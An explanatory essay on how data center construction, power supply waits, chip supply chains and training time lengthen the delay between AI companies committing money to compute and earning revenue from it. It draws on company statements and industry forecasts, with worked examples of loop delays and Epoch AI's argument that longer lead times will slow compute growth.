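# How build times and training times slow the reinvestment of AI revenue in computing power

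## The loop from revenue to computing power and back

AI companies earn money by selling the use of their models. They spend much of that money on computing power to run their current models and train better ones. More capacity and better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. The speed of this reinvestment loop depends on how much revenue each dollar of spending brings in and how long that revenue takes to arrive. A large data center takes years to plan and build, a model takes months to train, and customers take time to adopt what a company releases.

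OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its business as such a loop. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that computing power leads to stronger models, which lead to better products and wider use, which bring in revenue that funds the next round of computing power. Friar reported that OpenAI's computing power grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion over the same years. (The size of a very large data center is usually measured in gigawatts, or billions of watts of electrical power.)

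Friar concludes that revenue follows available compute and that more compute would have brought faster growth. That may well be right, but three yearly figures aren't enough to show it, because fast-growing sales also let a company buy more compute. The matching growth in revenue and compute also hides the delay between committing to compute and using it. Friar adds that OpenAI has to commit years in advance, so some of the capacity that ran in 2025 was probably contracted when the company earned a small fraction of $20 billion.

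Investors and lenders can and do cover such a gap, but revenue still matters because it pays for some compute directly and helps a company raise money for the rest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a company without revenue could not raise money or make deals for compute.

### One dollar through the loop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, notes that "compute" can mean a measure of calculations, the chips alone, or the chips together with the software and infrastructure around them. Here it means the chips together with the buildings and electricity needed to run them, since chips can't earn revenue without them.

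A single cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data center in Texas will use about as much electricity as Seattle, cost $32 billion in construction and equipment, and take around two years to build.

Suppose an AI company commits one dollar today to new compute. It signs a contract either to buy chips and construct a building for them or to lease capacity in a data center owned by a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The delay starts when the company signs rather than when it pays, because signing commits the dollar even though a lease may require little cash before the capacity is running.

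Someone then has to find a site, obtain permits and a power supply, build the data center, and install the chips. Each task has a lead time, the time from a firm order or decision to a working result. These start and end points are imprecise. Epoch AI uses the term for the whole span from planning a new AI model to deploying it, and acknowledges that the definition is tricky. For a chip factory, it starts counting when investors can credibly signal that they will pay, and stops somewhere between the first output, much of which may be faulty, and production at full capacity.

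Some of the work can be done at the same time, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the lead times. If a building and its power supply take 24 months and the chips take 12, the company can order the chips at any point in the first year and still have the computing power running after 24 months instead of 36. A project's critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets its finishing date, and here it runs through the building and its power supply. Getting both of those six months sooner would bring the whole project forward by six months, but getting the chips sooner would not speed it up.

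Once the compute is running, the company can train a model on it. The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images or other data until it has a broad base of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The later stages, called post-training, improve the model's skills and behavior. They need less compute and more human labor, and developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, and release the product. Customers pay for inference, which means running the trained model to answer users.

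The last step is revenue, which companies often report as run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled to a full year. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains that the usual method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by 12. In a later post, Willison (2026) quoted a Reuters Breakingviews account saying that Anthropic instead multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two.

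A fast-growing company's run-rate is well above the money it has taken in. Anthropic's run-rate passed $47 billion in May 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A run-rate helps in planning the next contract because it shows the current pace of sales, but the company can't spend money from sales it hasn't made yet.

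The loop delay is the time from when a company commits a dollar to compute until that compute earns revenue the company can reinvest. It is longer than what Epoch AI calls the lead time, which ends when the company deploys the model and so excludes the months customers take to adopt it.

### Serving an existing model or training a new one

How long a reinvested dollar takes to produce new revenue depends heavily on how the company uses the new computing power. Chips that run a model the company already sells may bring in revenue almost at once. If the company trains a new model instead, it must complete pre-training, post-training and testing, then release the model, before it can make the first sale.

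A deal from May 2026 shows how quickly the serving route can work. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. This gave it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. In the same announcement, it doubled some of the usage limits for its coding product and raised the limits for developers who build on its Claude Opus models, neither of which required a new model.

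The deal was quick only because the data center already existed. It transferred finished compute after someone else had committed the money and waited for the construction, so the industry as a whole still had to wait for the build. Higher limits don't automatically bring in more money, because subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay the same however much they use. But about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers on usage-based fees, according to Kahn. These customers pay more when they use more, so extra capacity there probably does turn into revenue quickly, provided that they want more than the company can currently serve.

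Anthropic still spent most of its compute money on developing future models. Kahn reports that in those six months it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion, about four-fifths of the total, on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The research spending brings in revenue later, if at all, and some of it goes into experiments that never contribute to a model customers use.

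In Amodei's simplified model of the industry, which he laid out for Patel, the split is more even. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of it serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, the other half trains new models, and $50 billion is left as profit. The company chooses the total in advance, but demand largely determines the split. If customers buy less than it expected, the spare chips go to research. If they buy more, research gets fewer. Amodei does not say so, but this means weak demand lengthens the average loop delay, because a larger share of the compute goes to research, the slower route back to revenue.

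Amodei points out that a company has to serve models to have something to sell, and has to keep training new ones or it will fall behind and lose its customers. The quick returns from serving depend on training that the company paid for earlier. In his stylized example, a model costs $1 billion to train in one year, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. But in that second year the company is already spending $10 billion to train the model's successor, so it loses money overall even though each model makes a profit.

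### Delays, costs and diminishing returns

A delay postpones a result without changing its size. Costs and diminishing returns also slow the loop, but by making the result smaller. If electricity becomes more expensive, a dollar buys less compute, even if that compute arrives just as quickly. With diminishing returns, each additional dollar achieves less than the one before.

Amodei discusses both a delay and diminishing returns in his conversation with Patel. When asked why a company shouldn't put more than half of its compute into research, he cites diminishing returns. Raising the share from 50% to 70% of a $100 billion budget gives only 1.4 times as much compute for training. Because the gains grow roughly with the logarithm of compute, each dollar of the extra $20 billion is worth much less than the dollars already spent, however fast construction is.

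He has not signed far larger contracts because he could get the timing wrong. In his example, AI of extraordinary ability arrives in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. A company that had bought trillions of dollars of compute for the earlier date would go bankrupt, even though the technology was just as good and the eventual market just as large.

If a company gets back two dollars for every dollar it invests and reinvests all of it, one dollar becomes $8 after three years when each round of the loop takes a year, but only $2 when a round takes three years. If rounds take a year but higher costs cut the return to $1.50 per dollar, the original dollar becomes about $3.40 after three years. In this example the longer delay slows growth more than the lower return does, but with other numbers the lower return could easily have the larger effect.

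The wait and the return can trade off. A company may be able to pay more to get its compute sooner, by renting finished capacity at a higher price or by spending heavily to speed up construction, though Epoch AI says there is little evidence on how much time extra spending saves. Waiting can also be expensive, because a borrower pays interest and chips lose value as newer ones come out. It still helps to estimate the wait and the return separately, and OpenAI appears to do so. Friar (2026) says in *The Work Now Within Reach* that before investing, the company looks at how much customer demand the investment would meet, how soon it would be in productive use, and whether it would earn enough to be worth the money.

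### Four quantities and an example firm

To work out what the delays do to the loop, one needs to estimate four quantities:

- The length of each delay, along with which delays overlap and which follow one another.
- The growth rate that results when a company keeps reinvesting through those delays.
- The smoothness of that growth. Revenue could rise steadily or in steps, as large blocks of compute come on and new models come out. Friar writes that OpenAI's growth is not perfectly smooth, and that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it.
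- The money a company must commit before the revenue to pay for it exists, which for Anthropic already comes to hundreds of billions of dollars.

As an example, a firm might have $10 billion of yearly revenue, close to the annualized figure that Amodei gave for Anthropic at the start of 2026. It needs 24 months to build new compute, 6 months to train and release a model on it, and another 6 months for revenue to follow. These values are round and illustrative, although 24 months matches Epoch AI's figure for Abilene and the upper end of the "year or two" that Amodei allows for building data centers.

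| Step | Length | Months since commitment, new model | Months since commitment, existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the compute and switch it on | 24 months | 24 | 24 |
| Train and release a model | 6 months | 30 | not needed |
| Revenue follows | 6 months | 36 | 24 to 30 |

If the firm trains a new model, its loop delay is 36 months. A dollar it commits in January 2027 buys compute that starts up in January 2029. The model trained on that compute goes on sale in July 2029, and the firm can reinvest the revenue in January 2030. If the firm serves an existing model instead, it saves the six months of training. It may also save most of the last six months if customers are already waiting for capacity, so its loop delay is between 24 and 30 months. In both cases, construction takes up at least two-thirds of the delay.

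The example leaves out some features of real projects. Builders often finish a very large data center one building at a time, so the first part can earn money while the last is still under construction. The firm also doesn't have to finish one round before starting the next. It receives revenue and can sign new contracts every month, so by the time its January 2027 dollar returns, it has made three years of further commitments.

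## How long data centers and their power supply take

The example firm needs 24 months to turn a signed commitment into working compute. Published figures for this step range from four months to more than four years. They differ mainly because people choose different start and end points for the measurement, though some builders are also faster than others.

### When the clock starts and stops

A measure of build time can start when a developer first plans a project, buys the land, gets the permits or clears the site. It can end when the building is complete, when the first chips draw power, or when the whole site reaches full capacity. Few published figures start from the signed contract, as the loop delay does, because satellite images can show cleared land but not contracts.

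Federal Reserve economists have measured the planning stage, which satellite images don't show. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) tracks about 1,700 US projects using a construction data company's records. The average project spent 11 months between plan and groundbreaking and another 9 months under construction. For projects worth more than $250 million, the averages were 15 and 20 months, or nearly three years in all. Half of the large projects that went ahead broke ground within 9 months of the plan, but a tenth took more than three years to do so.

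The economists estimate that construction takes 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(V) months, where V is the project's cost in billions of dollars. A $1 billion project takes about 19 months, and each doubling of the cost adds about a month and a half. For the $32 billion Stargate site in Abilene, the formula gives about 27 months, which is close to the real schedule. The match may be luck, though, because Abilene is far larger than any project they used to fit the formula.

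Other estimates cover different parts of the same process. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) starts from the permits. SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite, starts from land clearing, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026). *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, goes back to the purchase of the land. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the range of times for the very large sites that Epoch AI tracks.

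| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Land purchase | Delivery | Can exceed 4 years |
| Brandsaas and colleagues, large projects | First plan | Completion | About 35 months on average |
| Brandsaas and colleagues, large projects | Groundbreaking | Completion | About 20 months on average |
| Goldman Sachs | Permits | Completion | 18 to 24 months |
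| Business Report, from SynMax | Land clearing | Completion | 18 months (median) |
| GlobeSt, from Epoch AI | Start of construction | Operation | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years |

A firm that leases from a developer that already has land, permits and power can plan on 18 to 24 months, and the example firm is in that position. A firm that starts with only a plan should allow about three years. It should also allow for the chance that the project fails, since developers abandoned a third of the projects in the Federal Reserve sample.

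### Build times at the largest sites

Epoch AI times the construction of the largest US data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. It looks for three milestones: the first visible land clearing or construction, the first sign that a building is running, and the campus reaching a gigawatt of power capacity. Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, so Epoch AI assumes that it starts running 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then, Epoch AI moves the date to when the equipment appears.

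The resulting dates are approximate because clouds can hide the start of construction and companies disagree about what counts as operational. Many of the power estimates come from counting cooling units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts 80% of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size could easily move a gigawatt date by several months.

The table below shows how long some of these sites take to reach a gigawatt or more. The dates for Stargate, OpenAI's building program with Oracle and SoftBank, come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

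| Site | Construction began | Capacity reached | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis area | February 2025 | 1 GW, between January and June 2026 | 10 to 16 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Spring 2024 | 1.2 GW, summer 2026 (projected) | About 27 |
| Stargate Port Washington, Wisconsin | Early 2026 | 1.3 GW, late 2028 (projected) | About 33 |
| Stargate Saline Township, Michigan | Late 2025 | 1.4 GW, late 2028 (projected) | About 36 |
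| Stargate Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Late 2025 | 2.2 GW, late 2028 (projected) | About 36 |
| Stargate Milam County, Texas | Summer 2025 | 1.2 GW, late 2028 (projected) | About 39 |
| Stargate Shackelford County, Texas | Summer 2025 | 2.0 GW, late 2028 (projected) | About 39 |

Only the Colossus 2 row is based on observation. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected this site, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, to take 12 months, the fastest of five sites due to reach a gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI later recorded 239 megawatts of capacity for the site's computing equipment in mid-January 2026 and 946 megawatts in mid-June. Including cooling and other overheads, the total would have passed a gigawatt between those dates, so the 12-month estimate could well be right.

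The Stargate rows are projections, made in April 2026, of the time to full capacity. The sites in Shackelford and Doña Ana counties are planned at about two gigawatts, so they should pass one gigawatt sooner than the table suggests. Five of the sites have the same projected quarter, which looks more like a common deadline than five separate estimates.

### Why Colossus took 122 days

The best-known fast build is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, which took 122 days. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes xAI as saying it had been told to expect 24 months.

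Colossus had a large head start because xAI put it in a former Electrolux factory and didn't have to clear land or put up a building. The first phase was also fairly small. Epoch AI puts the site at 35 megawatts in August 2024, 139 in early September, and 340 the following July. So xAI probably built about 140 megawatts in the 122 days.

xAI also found ways around the wait for electricity. Epoch AI notes that the company may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them. For Colossus 2 it put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may have been a way to get faster approval. That speed had a legal price. The civil rights organization NAACP and two environmental groups sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. State regulators confirmed 46 turbines at the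 Mississippi site. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

A typical data center takes longer than 122 days to build, and that time is a poor target for a company that has to start with an empty field. At a more ordinary Google site in Omaha, builders began clearing land in November 2021, and Epoch AI dates the first 79-megawatt building to April 2024, more than 28 months later.

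A developer in New Jersey tried to match the pace of Colossus with a new building. In March 2025 it planned to use prefabricated parts to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Satellite images showed the shell going up very quickly, but the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 megawatts took 10 to 11 months, which they still call very fast by industry standards.

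### Announced dates and real ones

Announced capacity is a poor guide to how much will be ready on time. Business Report says that of the roughly 37 gigawatts of US capacity due in 2027, about 20 were at sites where land clearing had not begun by August 4, 2026. If clearing had begun at a site that day and construction took the median 18 months, the site would be finished in February 2028.

Ten days later, SynMax's *Placing the Bust* put the share of 2027 capacity without any cleared land at 39%, or about 14 gigawatts, which is 6 gigawatts less than the earlier count. Most of that gap must come from how the two counts define a start, because the same analysis finds that builders cleared land for about 46 gigawatts over six quarters, or less than one gigawatt every ten days. By either count, builders working at the median pace can't finish a large part of the 2027 capacity on time. For capacity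 due in 2026, the share without cleared land was only 10%.

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* also reviews a list of 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, that in September 2025 were due to open by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts opened on time. But about 10 gigawatts came online in the wider market, roughly half of it from projects that were not on the list. Because these unlisted projects made up for most of the late ones, the market total is more useful for forecasting the industry's computing power, while the on-time figure matters to a company waiting for a particular building.

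According to Goldman Sachs, about 72% of data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters have historically opened on time. The bank expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and about 50% of the capacity scheduled for the next two years.

Knuhtsen and colleagues object to headlines that half of all 2026 capacity would be late or canceled. One widely quoted estimate found that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts due that year were under construction, but by their count two large cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. They argue that such estimates treat press releases as construction schedules, then count a delay when a project with no financing or equipment isn't built on time. Their own forecast for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves changed by only about 1% in six months. A month later, Patrizio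 (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported an estimate by the energy intelligence firm Currence that 30% to 50% of 2026 capacity was likely to be late. That estimate may have the same weakness, since it also found just 5 gigawatts under construction.

These findings are compatible, because a forecaster who ignores weak projects from the start has little to revise even if around half of announced dates are missed. SynMax and SemiAnalysis both sell forecasts, so each has a reason to advertise its own accuracy, but they agree that physical progress is much better evidence than an announcement.

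The forecasts differ more for 2027. SynMax expects US completions in the low 20s of gigawatts. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts due that year at just 40 campuses already in advanced construction, and forecasts over 50 gigawatts worldwide. Part of the gap exists because SynMax's figure covers only the US, but the forecasters may also disagree about how much capacity will be finished.

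The dates given for a single building can differ widely, as they did at the Shackelford County site. The plan was for the first building to operate by the end of June 2026, less than ten months after land clearing. In January, SynMax saw foundations but no structure, and gave a median date of September 2027. By April, the roof was going on and the developer was promising the building for late 2026, according to Epoch AI. That date was for the handover to the tenant, who would still have to install the chips and switch them on.

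The lag between plans and construction makes total investment fairly predictable for about a year. Using plans on file in September 2025, Brandsaas and colleagues forecast that US data center investment would rise from an annual rate of $180 billion at the end of 2025 to about $370 billion by mid-2026. Most of their simulations fell between $240 billion and $450 billion, depending largely on whether a few giant projects went ahead. Beyond a year, the forecast depends on plans that nobody has made yet. For the end of 2027, it ranges from about $360 billion if new plans fall to a quarter of their recent pace to $930 billion if they double. The economists also assume that projects will move as quickly as they did in the past, so longer waits for power would delay the spending.

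### Current waits for power

Electricity supply is the most common reason to expect a data center project to take longer than the construction of its building. According to Business Report, about 600 gigawatts of proposed US projects still needed power in 2026, while signed construction or supply agreements with utilities covered only 183 gigawatts.

A grid connection is usually the cheapest source of power and often the slowest. Morgan Lewis' *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* (2026), a law firm's review, puts the processing time at around 53 months nationally. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses waits of 2.5 to 5 years depending on the state, although these figures come from power plants joining the grid and are only a proxy for data centers. In several metropolitan areas the wait has reached 7 to 10 years, according to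 Knuhtsen and colleagues.

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, can delay a project even after the utility has approved it. Those that connect power plants to high-voltage lines take more than three years on average to arrive. A small part can also cause delays, as suppliers quote three to five years for one type of insulated connector used in large transformers. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that several major manufacturers have sold their main equipment lines three to four years ahead, and that expanding production can take two to three years.

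Gas turbines let a data center generate its own electricity, but many companies are ordering them. US orders reached 51 gigawatts in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists of four to seven years for new turbines. In their model, they use 36 months for turbine delivery, the fastest a manufacturer reported, and 40 months to build a simple gas plant.

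Builders can do most of the construction while they wait for the turbine. The model assumes that only 30% of the 40 months of construction has to follow the turbine's delivery at month 36, so the plant takes 36 + 0.3 × 40 = 48 months. Adding the full construction time to the wait for the turbine would give 76 months, which is more than two years too long.

Other kinds of on-site power can be much quicker. Newkirk and colleagues allow 24 months for solar panels with batteries, including permits. Temporary turbines and fuel cells are also options if the site has enough gas. Projects that rely at least partly on their own generation make up fewer than 10% of announced large data centers but nearly half of the announced capacity, according to Currence estimates reported by Patrizio.

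### A late transformer and an idle building

Suppose the example firm commits to a data center for 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The data center would cost about $4 billion at Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with about $1.3 billion for construction and the rest for servers and networking. The firm signs in month 0 and orders the transformer the same day. The durations below are illustrative, and the 20-month transformer wait assumes the developer already has a place in the manufacturer's queue.

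| Task | Original plan | Transformer nine months late |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and site preparation | Months 0 to 6 | Months 0 to 6 |
| Building and cooling | Months 6 to 21 | Months 6 to 21 |
| Transformer delivery | Month 20 | Month 29 |
| Chip delivery | Month 21 | Month 21 |
| Connection, installation and testing | Months 21 to 24 | Months 29 to 32 |
| Compute running | Month 24 | Month 32 |

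In the original plan, the permits and the building are on the critical path. The transformer has one month to spare, so if it arrives nine months late, the project is delayed by eight months, while the finished building stands empty. If the firm trains a new model on the site, its loop delay grows from 36 months to 44.

Newkirk and colleagues value a chip-hour at $2.40, the going rental rate for an H100. At that rate, 100,000 chips are worth about $175 million a month, so eight idle months cost roughly $1.4 billion, more than the firm paid for the building. If the firm sees the delay coming, it can reduce the loss by using the chips at another site or postponing their delivery, but it can't do much about the rest of the project.

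### What it costs to save time

Companies can save time by opening a site in phases. At Abilene, Epoch AI recorded 105 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2025, about a year before the projected completion date. At Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, capacity rose from 398 megawatts in June 2025 to 626 in December and 910 the following March. If a site opens in four equal phases, after 15, 19, 23 and 27 months, the average wait for computing power is 21 months instead of 27. That shortens the average loop delay, but it doesn't help a company that needs the whole site for a single training run.

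Developers can also save time by ordering equipment with long delivery times before the design is final. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that large cloud companies now secure transformers and switchgear well before their buildings go up. In the example, ordering eight months earlier would have removed the whole delay. But developers who order early risk money before they know whether the project will go ahead. For on-site power systems, buyers commonly pay 10% to 15% up front to hold a place in the queue. If a project fails, a company with many sites can move the equipment to another one, but a small developer with one site probably can't, and may not be able to afford the deposit.

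SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which examined 138 projects due in 2025, finds that the median build has become five months shorter, partly because builders use standard designs and prefabricated parts. In some projects, Meta installed chips in fabric structures that workers put up before the permanent walls were ready. One of these Meta projects was the fastest in the sample, but SynMax left them out of its medians because of their special use and higher operating risk.

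SynMax also concludes that large projects no longer take longer than small ones. That conflicts with the Federal Reserve results and with Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which holds that larger expansions take longer. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because large campuses made up 94% of the SynMax sample, leaving few small projects for comparison. SynMax also timed only construction, not the wait for electricity, which can be longer for large sites.

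On-site power saves that wait but usually costs more per unit of electricity. To compare the options, Newkirk and colleagues add the value of lost compute to the ordinary cost of energy:

Speed-adjusted cost = present value of (capital + operating costs + lost compute) ÷ present value of energy delivered

Grid power is generally the cheapest option on ordinary cost alone. When the cost of idle chips is included, solar panels and batteries wired directly to the data center, without conversion to alternating current, are the cheapest modeled option in 85% of US locations. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

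The figures for a single chip make this result less surprising. An H100 uses about 0.9 kilowatts, including its share of the server. In the paper's West Texas example, solar power costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, while grid power in the cheapest regions costs less than $0.06. Solar therefore adds about $1,700 a year per chip, before cooling. A year of the chip's time rents for about $21,000, so starting one year earlier covers the extra electricity cost for about 12 years. The grid is still the better choice in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where a connection takes about three years and solar would save only one.

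The calculation probably overstates the value of speed, because it assumes the firm owns the chips throughout the wait. A firm facing five years without power would buy its chips later and keep the money in the meantime. The model also covers a facility of about 131 megawatts, far smaller than the Stargate sites, and leaves out the temporary turbines and fuel cells that some builders now use. The conclusion still has some room for error, since solar beats the grid at the median location as long as a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61.

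Generating power on site can also create a new bottleneck. At the New Mexico Stargate site, the developers planned two gas-fired plants, each with emissions just below the limit that would have required a stricter permit. State regulators doubted that the plants could stay below it, and in April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells. Fuel cells pollute less but still need gas, and the pipeline to supply it was denied a right-of-way and then faced a full federal review. In June Oracle still told investors that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues had by then moved their estimate for first power to 2029.

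## How long chips take, and why larger expansions take longer

In the example firm's schedule, the chips arrive in month 21 and cause no delay. This schedule works as long as existing chip factories can fill the order. A much larger order may have to wait until a manufacturer expands a factory or builds a new one, so the wait for chips tends to get longer as the reinvestment loop grows.

Chips may already be a tighter limit than electricity for companies that secured their power early. In January 2026, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, called its own output the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of TSMC's earnings call. TSMC reasoned that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier.

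### The waits along the supply chain

Epoch AI estimates that a company buying tens of thousands of finished accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, waits about half a year. Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for its successor, the H100. Those figures are from earlier generations, and TSMC has since run short of capacity, so the wait for current chips could well be longer.

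An accelerator also needs memory. In a step called advanced packaging, the manufacturer mounts the processor next to stacks of fast memory chips, so a shortage of either packaging or memory delays the finished product. TSMC's packaging capacity was still short in July 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The company welcomed rivals' packaging because it would let TSMC sell more processors.

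The evidence on memory is secondhand. On a call in spring 2026, ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, reported that most of its memory customers had sold out for the year and expected shortages to last beyond 2026, even with large expansions (summarized by Dolphin Research). Memory makers also compete with processor designers for some of the same factory lines, because TSMC uses its 3-nanometer process, one of its most advanced, to make the bottom layer of some memory stacks.

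To make more advanced chips, manufacturers need more extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells. ASML takes about 22 weeks to build and test one and is trying to cut that to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Buyers wait much longer than that because ASML had nearly sold out its 2027 production by July 2026. A manufacturer ordering a machine at the end of 2026 would probably get it in 2028, which roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate of 12 to 18 months for delivery. Installing the equipment and raising output bring the total time to expand an existing factory to about two years.

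Manufacturers can get some extra output sooner by upgrading machines they already own. ASML's upgrade and service sales reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than forecast, according to finance chief Roger Dassen in the *ASML Holding NV Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). TSMC is also converting equipment from its older 5-nanometer process to make 3-nanometer chips.

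A new factory takes much longer. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Much of the work comes after the building is finished. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory by April 2026, but it expects volume production there only in the third quarter of 2027.

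TSMC can get a new factory into production faster at a site it already runs. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometer factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due to start in the first half of 2028, less than two years later (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript). TSMC may have started preparing before the announcement, and the factory will need more time to reach full output.

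| What someone orders | Approximate wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | 6 months | Epoch AI, for earlier chips |
| EUV and other factory equipment | 12 to 18 months | Epoch AI |
| More capacity in an existing factory | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| A new factory at full output | 3 to 5 years | TSMC |
| A new manufacturing process and the capacity to use it | 5 to 7 years | TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) |

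These waits overlap, because a manufacturer can order machines while it puts up the building. The five to seven years in the last row include developing the technology, so they don't apply to a company that only wants more chips of an existing kind.

### Why Epoch AI expects growth to slow

Epoch AI argues in a 2025 article on lead times that these waits will slow the growth of AI companies' computing power. When the article came out, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute. Its yearly spending on compute had grown about 2.2 times in a year, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at that rate, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay that to around 2035.

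One reason larger expansions take longer is that investors don't know what return a much larger investment would bring. In an economic model called GATE, the best investment in AI today is $25 trillion, but Epoch AI doubts that result and expects investors to be far more cautious. They would pay for a tenfold expansion, wait for the resulting products to earn money, and then decide whether to continue, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once.

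The other part is that each round takes longer than the last, because larger expansions run into slower constraints:

| Main constraint | One company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
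| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From this, Epoch AI derives a rule that every tenfold increase in compute adds about one year to the lead time. The table supports that as an average, since the lead time rises from almost nothing to about four and a half years over the four tenfold increases from $30 million to $300 billion.

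If the example firm's orders became ten times as large, then under the rule its build time would rise from 24 months to 36 and its loop delay from 36 months to 48.

The wait grows unevenly, though. In the table, it grows by half a year to a year between $3 billion and $30 billion, and by two to three years between $30 billion and $300 billion. Nearly all of the second increase comes from needing a new chip factory. The forecast for a trillion-dollar cluster therefore depends heavily on the last row, which is also based on the least experience, since no AI company had ever placed an order that large.

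Epoch AI applies the argument to a company's whole stock of compute. A company could still grow its largest training runs fivefold each year for another year or two by using more of its chips for training.

### How two years of delay become five

In the forecast without delays, the company grows from $15 billion in mid-2025 to $1 trillion in late 2030. That is about a 67-fold increase, which takes 5.3 years when growing 2.2 times a year.

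The delay is harder to reproduce. Growing 67-fold takes 1.8 tenfold increases. If each adds a year, the final expansion should take 1.8 years longer than an expansion takes today, which would move the trillion-dollar cluster only to 2032. Epoch AI says the rest of the delay comes from delays accumulating, but doesn't give the calculation.

One assumption that yields about five years is that the extra wait slows every step along the way. Suppose that growing 2.2-fold used to take one year and now takes one year plus whatever the rule has added to the lead time by then. The step from $15 billion to $33 billion takes about 1.2 years. Four steps later, going from about $350 billion to $770 billion takes 2.5 years. Each step has to finish before the next one starts, so the extra waits add up:

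Total delay ≈ a × log₁₀(2.2) × n² ÷ 2

Here *a* is the number of years the rule adds per tenfold increase, and *n* is the number of years that growth would take without the delay. With *a* = 1 and *n* = 5.3, the total is about 4.9 years, which moves late 2030 to late 2035.

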